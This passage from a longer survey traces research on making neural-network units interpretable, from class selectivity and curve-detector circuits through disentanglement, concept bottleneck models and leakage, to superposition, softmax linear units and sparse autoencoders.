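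Training for class selectivity therefore discourages units from representing any concept that several classes share. If the 1980s argument for sharing units is right, this should reduce accuracy, because what the network learns about one class no longer helps with the others. Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied the term only to the first three layers or only to the last three, though one might expect more harm from the early layers, where sharing seems most useful.

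Morcos and colleagues say that they did not test selectivity for features in general. Other kinds of selectivity may well help. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that deleting units tuned to edges at a particular angle did more damage than deleting less tuned ones. Their own experiments are good evidence against forcing units to specialise in output classes, but they don't measure how much it would hurt performance to have units stand for concepts such as "animal" or "curve".

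### Reading the connections

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons when they wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which draws its examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. The essay makes three claims, which they call speculative. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand, each corresponding to a direction in a layer and often to a single neuron. The second is that the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

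Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in an early layer that detect curves, each at a different angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they generated an image to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible, the image showed curves. The ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it less showed less perfect curves. Artificial drawings of curves also activated the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated a picture, one neuron's activation fell and that of the next neuron in the family rose.

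The other three arguments rest on the connections. Each curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a simple detector to a full one at the same angle, with one weight for each position in the image patch. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the full detector becomes active when simple detectors find pieces of curve in the right places. In the next layer, the neurons that use the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues then used their understanding of the circuit to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

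This is better evidence about a unit's meaning than a Network Dissection score, because it covers weak activations as well as strong ones and explains where the activation comes from and what the network does with it. But it takes a lot of work per neuron, and curves are a relatively easy case. Olah and colleagues also didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and they could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons. They thought most neurons, or in some cases other directions, were understandable, but they based this on experience rather than a count.

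Olah and colleagues support the claim that features recur across networks by reporting curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. The claim fits the good matches Li and colleagues found in the first layers. The poor matches in later layers are harder to reconcile with it, unless the same features recur there as directions that don't line up with single units.

Olah and colleagues regarded polysemantic neurons, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between concepts that nobody can read separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already found that units in the hidden layers near the output tend to respond to several different concepts. An image generated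 to activate one of these units as strongly as possible blended a yellow dog with a bathtub.

Olah and colleagues saw two possible solutions to the problem of neurons with several meanings. Researchers might "unfold" a finished network so that each such neuron becomes several pure features, or they might train networks that don't develop such neurons at all. Bau and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that many interpretable units appear in state-of-the-art models, and it identifies as an open problem how to train models whose units separate concepts better.

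## From 2013 to 2022: attempts to require meaningful variables

Researchers had already published work on Bau and colleagues' open problem. Some added a term to the loss and hoped that each unit would come to represent one property without anyone naming it. Others named the properties in advance and trained the units to match them.

### Separating factors without labels

In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent proposed that a good representation should disentangle the factors of variation, meaning the separate properties that make one input differ from another. In pictures of an object, these might be its shape, its position and the direction of the light. Such factors tend to change independently, and usually only a few change from one moment to the next.

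They distinguished disentangling from invariance. A dog detector that ignores lighting discards information about it, which does no harm unless another task needs that information. A disentangled representation keeps information about both the dog and the lighting but stores them separately, and they advised discarding as little information as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a new task may depend on only one or a few factors, so a network that had already separated them could learn it quickly. On this view, readable units would improve performance.

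The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. For each unit, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

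The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well, averaged over the random draws. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, and KL measures how far apart they are. The reference is normally an independent standard bell curve for each unit, in which case each unit adds ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) to the KL term. A unit that doesn't depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and adds nothing. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and raising β increases the penalty for encoding information about the image. Because the reference distribution treats the units as independent, researchers hoped that each unit would come to represent a different factor.

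Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose two independent factors, such as the size s and brightness b of a shape, each follow a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (s − b)/√2 and v = (s + b)/√2

Like s and b, u and v are independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the rotation can therefore generate the same images with the same frequencies from u and v as from s and b. But u and v each mix size with brightness, and the images alone provide no evidence about which pair is the true one.

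This is the rotation from the dog and snow example. It also works for factors that don't follow bell curves, because one can convert each factor to a bell curve by matching ranks, rotate, and convert back. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all data, but real data may have structure that makes the factors recoverable. For example, if the factors combine linearly and don't follow bell curves, an older technique called independent component analysis can recover them. Any method has to rely on some assumption of this kind that holds for the data.

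To see how well existing assumptions worked, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods, each at six penalty strengths, on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using 50 random seeds for every combination. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

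They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they chose the settings that scored best by one measure on one data set, then tested them by another measure on another data set, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, notes that the measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled.

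Locatello and colleagues also didn't find the expected gain in learning speed. When they compared each model's accuracy on a new task after 100 labelled examples with its accuracy after 10,000, models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably learn from fewer examples. The researchers caution that few of their models were reliably disentangled, so models trained with some labels might do better. Still, a unit whose meaning depends this much on the seed is not stable in the stronger sense. The most direct remedy is for people to supply the meanings.

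### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued for using models that are interpretable from the start whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She objected to the common practice of training a black box and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She argued that nobody would need the black box if the simpler model matched it perfectly. A model that matches 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

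An explanation can predict a black box's outputs well while relying on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than on race itself.

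COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. CORELS finds the list that minimises

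share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

Short models also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect accurate simple models in other areas too. The Rashomon set of a problem contains every model whose error is within some margin ε of the best:

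{f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

Because data are finite, many models that make different predictions may fit them about equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that simple functions can approximate closely, and so includes simple models too. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, and she takes this as evidence that such sets are often large.

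The weak step in Rudin's argument is inferring that a large set of accurate models contains a simple one. All the models in such a set could be complicated, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold. Even if a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. Zhou and colleagues' rotated AlexNet supports part of the argument, since it shows that networks of almost equal accuracy can differ greatly in readability. But the original and rotated versions were both large networks, far more complex than a model with three rules.

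### From tables to images and text

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already have names. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A readable additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input, won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports that the black boxes performed no better. Models of such data can be readable largely because people had already chosen meaningful quantities to record.

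Images are harder because a pixel has no fixed meaning. Rudin accepts that a rule using only a few pixels would make no sense, so she looks instead at how people explain their own judgements, often by pointing to parts of a picture. Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that works this way. During training it picks out typical parts of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it classifies a new image by a weighted sum of similarities to these parts. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. However, an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so a user can see which two patches were matched but not why they were scored as similar.

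Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The most accurate models used a small number of meaningful features, which the team found by repeatedly interpreting its results and reprocessing the data. This is a good argument for readable models when people can work out what matters in a ticket. It applies much less to a language model, which has to continue text on any subject. Nobody has a short list of named features for that task.

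### A layer of named concepts

For images, people can supply the missing column names by labelling each image with concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The layers up to and including that one, g, predict the concepts from the image x. The remaining layers, f, predict the answer from the concepts alone, so the whole network computes f(g(x)). Other researchers had built similar systems in 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate.

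Training uses two losses. One measures errors in the final answer y, and the other measures errors in each concept cⱼ:

loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Minimising both at once gives a joint bottleneck, in which λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues also trained sequential bottlenecks, where g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's predictions. In an independent bottleneck, f learns from the true concept labels instead.

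They tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
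| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where doctors already define the grade by these concepts. The sequential model matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy, though joint training made the loss smaller.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training. On the birds, linear readouts from its layers got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Training for concepts evidently helps when people know in advance which ones they want.

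The main advantage of a bottleneck is that a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that what the network labeled a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur unit and let the network recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on knee grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved a lot, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts.

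The bird results are probably optimistic. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, and their simulated expert never made a mistake. They did not test real radiologists working with the model.

### Concept leakage

A unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, a problem called concept leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of training on concept labels. An early paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021), found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Joint training was an obvious possible cause, since it optimizes g to pass f any information that improves the answer.

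In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage also happens without joint training. They trained a bottleneck with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then fixed those units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two outputs. The true labels for both concepts were "no" on every picture, so the labels contained no information and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

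The extra information is in how low the probability is when the answer is "no". For example, a 9 might get a probability of 0.03 for "is a 4" because it looks a little like one, while a 0 might get 0.001. Both mean "not a 4", but the next layer can use the difference to help predict the digit. More generally, the probability reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it carries some information about the whole input.

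In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. A model given the true yes/no values of those two concepts ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time. It had passed information about the missing concept through the two units, and either unit alone predicted that concept fairly well.

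Leakage undermines accountability because someone might believe that a diagnosis depended on "increased tremors" when it depended on other information encoded in the tremor unit.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious repairs didn't fully prevent leakage. When they added a spare unit for the missing concept, it didn't consistently learn it. Removing correlations between units left some leakage, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the differences between weak and strong "no" answers, but enough yes/no answers, even to meaningless questions, can still identify an input quite precisely.

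Rounding works better in some settings. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) combined it with estimates of the model's uncertainty. On artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the answer, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

Ordinary concept bottleneck models are trained so that each unit predicts its concept, but the unit can also carry other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the requirement that the concept predict the unit. If knowing whether a bird has black wings is enough to work out the unit's value, the unit can carry little other information.

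Other researchers let the network use the image as well as the concepts, so the answer no longer needs to leak through the named units. But Koh and colleagues had pointed out that with this design, a person who corrects a concept can't be sure the correction takes effect, because the network may also be inferring that concept directly from the image.

### Taking the concepts from the network

Concept bottlenecks needed hand-labelled concepts, so researchers could use them only on data sets that someone had annotated. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how image-text models such as CLIP removed this restriction. Researchers could get a list of concepts from a language model and use CLIP to estimate which were present in each image. But these lists often fitted the task badly. For example, lists for pictures of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a picture cannot show.

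In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano and MIT took the concepts from the network itself. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary image classifier. For each direction the autoencoder learned, they showed GPT-4.1 images that did and did not activate it and asked GPT-4.1 to name the difference. GPT-4.1 then marked whether each concept was present in each of up to 1,000 images. The researchers then trained a new concept layer on these marks and a classifier on top of it. They did not use the autoencoder's own activations as the bottleneck, because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what activates a direction. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

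Leakage is a particular danger with so many concepts. If a layer has n activations and the bottleneck has at least n units, each a different weighted sum of those activations, the next layer can recover the original activations regardless of what the units are named. Earlier studies had found that random words could work as well as real concepts with bottlenecks this large.

De Santis and colleagues therefore limited how many concepts each decision could depend on. A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight in the classifier, and they counted how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the count is three. They adjusted the classifier until the average count was five. Some predictions therefore use more than five concepts, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*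 describes this as a restriction to five for each prediction.

At this limit, the bottleneck identified 73.7% of birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 69.1% for the best earlier bottleneck in the comparison. On ImageNet it scored 72.2%, compared with 76.2% for the original. The drop in accuracy was larger for skin lesions, from 79.4% to 72.8%.

The limit reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. On the birds, real concepts beat random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but the advantage largely disappeared at ten or more. Even at low counts, random words did much better than chance. This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, because some of the accuracy may come from information that the concept names don't describe.

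### Does a label give a unit its meaning?

All these methods attach words to numbers, and the arithmetic would be the same with different words. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this objection to models usually considered readable. Its example is a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, and either can wet the pavement. If someone replaces every label with a random string, the model makes the same calculations but no longer looks easy to understand. The same diagram could describe how temperature and exercise affect sleep. In a logical or probabilistic model, whether a node called "tree" tracks trees is as open a question as it is for a neuron.

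One commenter on the essay agreed but thought size mattered. People can probably work out what five unlabelled variables stand for, but probably not 5,000. Neither a model with a trillion variables nor one with a quadrillion is readable in practice. This distinction preserves much of Rudin's case for short rule lists, though someone still has to check that "prior offences" was recorded properly.

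People can test whether a unit represents a property by changing that property in the input and seeing whether the unit changes, or by changing everything else and seeing whether the unit stays the same. Koh and colleagues did something close to the second test when they pasted birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of scene, and at test time they shuffled the scenes. The joint bottleneck got 7% of concepts wrong, about twice its error rate on the ordinary photographs, so its units still responded mostly to the birds. It misidentified the species in 48% of the images, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

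People can also test a unit by changing its value and seeing how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in training on the knee X-rays, inserting the true concept values made the grades slightly worse. The later layers had evidently learned to use information in the units other than the labeled concepts. But an improvement wouldn't rule out such leaked information, because correcting a wrong concept can help the answer more than losing the leaked information hurts it. Mahinpei and colleagues' check helps in that case, because if two concepts are independent, nobody should be able to predict one from the other's unit.

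These tests apply equally to a node in a logical model and a neuron in a network, and they define "stable meaning" without relying on the label. But they cover only the changes that someone thinks to try. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a bottleneck has learned the intended concept or something that tends to occur with it, because the part of the network that predicts the concepts remains a black box.

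## From 2022 to 2025: superposition and the turn to extracting features after training

Concept bottlenecks work when people can list the relevant concepts in advance, which nobody can do for a general language model. Researchers who wanted readable language models therefore needed to know why ordinary units mix several meanings. From 2022 the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Superposition is harder to undo than the rotated dog and snow code. Rotating that code back gives each concept its own unit again, but no rotation can give every feature its own unit in a layer with more features than units.

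### The toy model

To find out whether training really produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* so that they knew every feature in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

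h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, which is one column of the table W. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the output for that feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum contains the feature's own value and also interference from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to Wᵢ. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

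where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

Without a ReLU, storing more than m features never helps the network, and training keeps the m most important ones. Adding the ReLU makes no difference while most features are active most of the time. As features become sparser, the network starts to store extra ones by letting features share dimensions, starting with the less important ones. It often puts two features in opposite directions, such as +1 and −1 on a single axis. When only one is active, the other's output is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, but when both are active at full strength, they cancel and the network loses both.

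### Five features in two dimensions

The directions of five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, settle into a regular pentagon when there are only two dimensions. Suppose the features are dog, snow, car, piano and bridge, in that order around the circle, and every direction has length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so the dot product of their directions is cos 72° = 0.309. For features that aren't neighbours, the dot product is cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference from one neighbour.

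| Image contains | Dog | Snow | Car | Piano | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and car | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature, though at 0.691 instead of 1. It can correct this by making the directions about 1.2 units long and lowering the bias to −0.447. It also recovers two neighbouring features when they occur together. But when a picture contains a dog and a car, it recovers neither. The dog output is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the same happens to the car. The snow output gets 0.309 from each of them, less the bias, so it is weakly positive even though the picture has no snow.

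The information is already lost before the ReLU. The dog and car directions add up to 0.618 times the snow direction, so the two numbers in the network's middle layer are the same for "dog and car" as for snow at a strength of 0.618. No method can distinguish these two inputs using that layer alone.

This trade-off is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. The alternative is a clean code that gives dog and snow a unit each and always outputs the average value for the other three features. Suppose for simplicity that active features always have the value 1. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 1.1% of inputs have exactly two active features that aren't neighbours, and the average squared error is about 0.04 for the pentagon and about 0.14 for the clean code. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's error rises to 1.47 and the clean code's to 0.75.

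When features are rare, keeping units clean therefore means that the network must either have five units instead of two or ignore three of the features. Elhage and colleagues easily removed superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty on the size of the activations, but this raised the loss. They expect the tradeoff to be severe in language models, where many features are extremely rare. For example, a model may represent facts about people whose names make up less than one in a million of the word fragments in its training data.

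They also point out that the real constraint is computation, not the number of units. In the most common architectures, every unit uses some computation on every input. A mixture-of-experts model divides its units into blocks and runs only a few blocks at a time, so it can have many more units for the same computation. If only the active units in a network used computation, superposition might offer little advantage.

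A further experiment showed that networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weak activations would come from a mixture of features. This may be why Shabalin and Piotrowski found that labels based on strong activations did worse over a neuron's whole range of activations.

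The toy models prove that superposition can happen, but not that it is the main reason neurons in real networks are polysemantic. Researchers challenged that explanation in October and November 2026.

### Softmax linear units

Three months before the toy models appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to make language models whose neurons were easier to read. They replaced the usual nonlinearity, which treats each neuron separately, with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

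SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is close to 1 for a value much larger than all the others and close to 0 for small values. An activation of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The activation (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but is spread over four neurons, and it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter as long. The function therefore leaves features that lie along one neuron's axis almost unchanged and suppresses features that use many neurons.

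With no other change, these models did only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers then followed the new function with a normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size. With this step, the new models did about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size, at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To measure readability, team members examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The team didn't know why, but neurons in larger models may represent more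 sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

The neurons appeared to become easier to read with almost no loss of performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that other features were still present and hidden from view. The softmax shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the normalisation step can enlarge it again. The team inspected the neurons before normalisation, where such features would be too small to notice. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". A member of the team sorted about a thousand of its activations, and many more of the weak ones were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. He knew which activations were which as he sorted them, so this is only suggestive. But performance fell when the architecture suppressed spread-out features and recovered when they could be enlarged again, as one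 would expect if the models relied on superposition.

The team later noted that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can look monosemantic when strongly active but still have several meanings at lower activations. So the 60% is best read as the share of neurons with a readable main meaning. Someone who relied on those meanings could wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

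### Clean neurons at the same loss

Toy models gave more encouraging results. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly projected 512 features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. About eight features were active at a time. To score each neuron, they presented the features one by one and divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations across all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

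Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so a researcher could choose a more interpretable network without losing accuracy. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. Networks trained at low rates had mostly polysemantic neurons.

Jermyn and colleagues also found a way to steer training towards monosemantic solutions. Their monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive when it receives only weak interference from other features. They therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active, so gradient descent had no gradient to follow. They gently pushed the biases towards zero, which gradually activated neurons, and training then reached highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried.

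The drawback was that the network needed more neurons than there were features, and doubling the neurons roughly doubles the weights. When the researchers tried to save computation with simple forms of sparsity, the loss rose substantially. Even their most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which mostly adjusted how confident the output was. Language models probably have far more features than neurons, so this solution can't simply be applied to them.

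### Should training encourage monosemantic neurons?

In real networks, two groups came to opposite conclusions about whether monosemantic neurons help. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning from Emergence* that large models do well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They silenced neurons that responded to French text in language models of three sizes, and the loss on French rose less in the larger models. This doesn't show that neurons in the larger models were less specialised, because those models may have had more neurons for French.

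Wang and colleagues tested their hypothesis by discouraging monosemantic neurons during training. They scored a neuron's activation z by how far it was from the neuron's average z̄, relative to its usual variance s²:

φ = (z − z̄)² / s²

For the neurons with the highest scores, Wang and colleagues replaced z with the average. On its own, this replacement can have the unwanted effect of raising those neurons' activations. Suppose a neuron is usually at 1 and rises to 7 for cats. If the rest of the network receives 1 when there is a cat, gradient descent will push that number back up, which may raise the neuron's own activation from 7 to 8. They therefore reversed the sign of the gradient, so that the same push lowers the activation from 7 to 6.

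The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. The largest image classifier they tested scored 85.1% before and 85.1% or 85.2% afterwards. One comparison also counts against their explanation, because the obvious replacement method made neurons in that classifier slightly more monosemantic by their own measure and still scored 85.1%. The benefit may instead come from teaching the network not to rely on any one neuron, whatever that neuron's meaning.

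Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link with model size. Using a measure based on neurons' weights and biases, they found no consistent trend. The two largest versions of GPT-2 were more monosemantic than the medium one, but the still larger GPT-Neo was less monosemantic than all three. They also studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and found that it made the early layers of GPT-2 models more monosemantic on the same measure.

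They also added a penalty that made a model's activations on different inputs less alike. With Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the share of responses that another model judged non-toxic rose from 44% to 56%. With the newer Llama 3, it rose only from 56% to 57%. A simpler penalty that encouraged small activations raised Llama 2's share to 50%.

However, the similarity of activations is a poor measure of whether units are readable. Yan and colleagues measured it as the cosine similarity between activations on different inputs, and rotating a layer doesn't change any of these cosines. The local and rotated versions of the dog and snow code would therefore get the same score, although only the local version has readable units. Wang and colleagues' measure gives a neuron that rarely activates a high score when it does, even if the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

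The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues showed that discouraging rare, strong activations can help slightly, and Yan and colleagues showed that making activations more varied can help in preference training. Neither group measured how well people could say what a unit meant. Their results, like Leavitt and Morcos's experiments on class selectivity, leave open whether units with nameable meanings would make a network better or worse.

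### Why Anthropic gave up on clean neurons

Anthropic's researchers had hoped that even a poor model without superposition would be useful for research. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they abandoned the plan to build one. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

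The reason is how developers score language models, usually with cross-entropy loss. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty when the neuron is on and has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

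If the loss is instead squared error, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the four words, then both versions of the neuron score exactly 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error, so their readable solutions could have as low a loss as the others, but a language model's might not. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture couldn't produce a fully monosemantic language model.

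That conclusion seems too strong for a one-neuron example. With four neurons, each situation could have its own, and the loss would fall to zero. The situations are pushed to share because there are too few units, as in the pentagon. Researchers later returned to the idea by training models with very few connections.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues turned instead to extracting features from a finished model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations x of one layer. Its encoder calculates how strongly each entry i in a long list of directions is active:

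fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its entry's activation:

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second favours solutions with few active entries. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary. It can have many more entries than there are units, so each feature can have its own even if the network stores features in superposition.

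In the pentagon example, even if a dictionary's five entries matched all five features, the autoencoder would still encode a dog and a car together as snow. "Snow at 0.618" rebuilds the activation just as well as "dog at 1 and car at 1", and its penalty is 0.618λ instead of 2λ. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room between directions and should make such errors rarer. But the penalty still favors short descriptions, whether or not they match what was in the input.

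Bricken and colleagues used a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Some entries responded to things that no single neuron picked out, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The researchers argue that the typical entry is interpretable. They took no position on whether the entries are what the model is really made of or just a convenient description, and they found no single number that measured how good a dictionary was.

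The next step was a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries.

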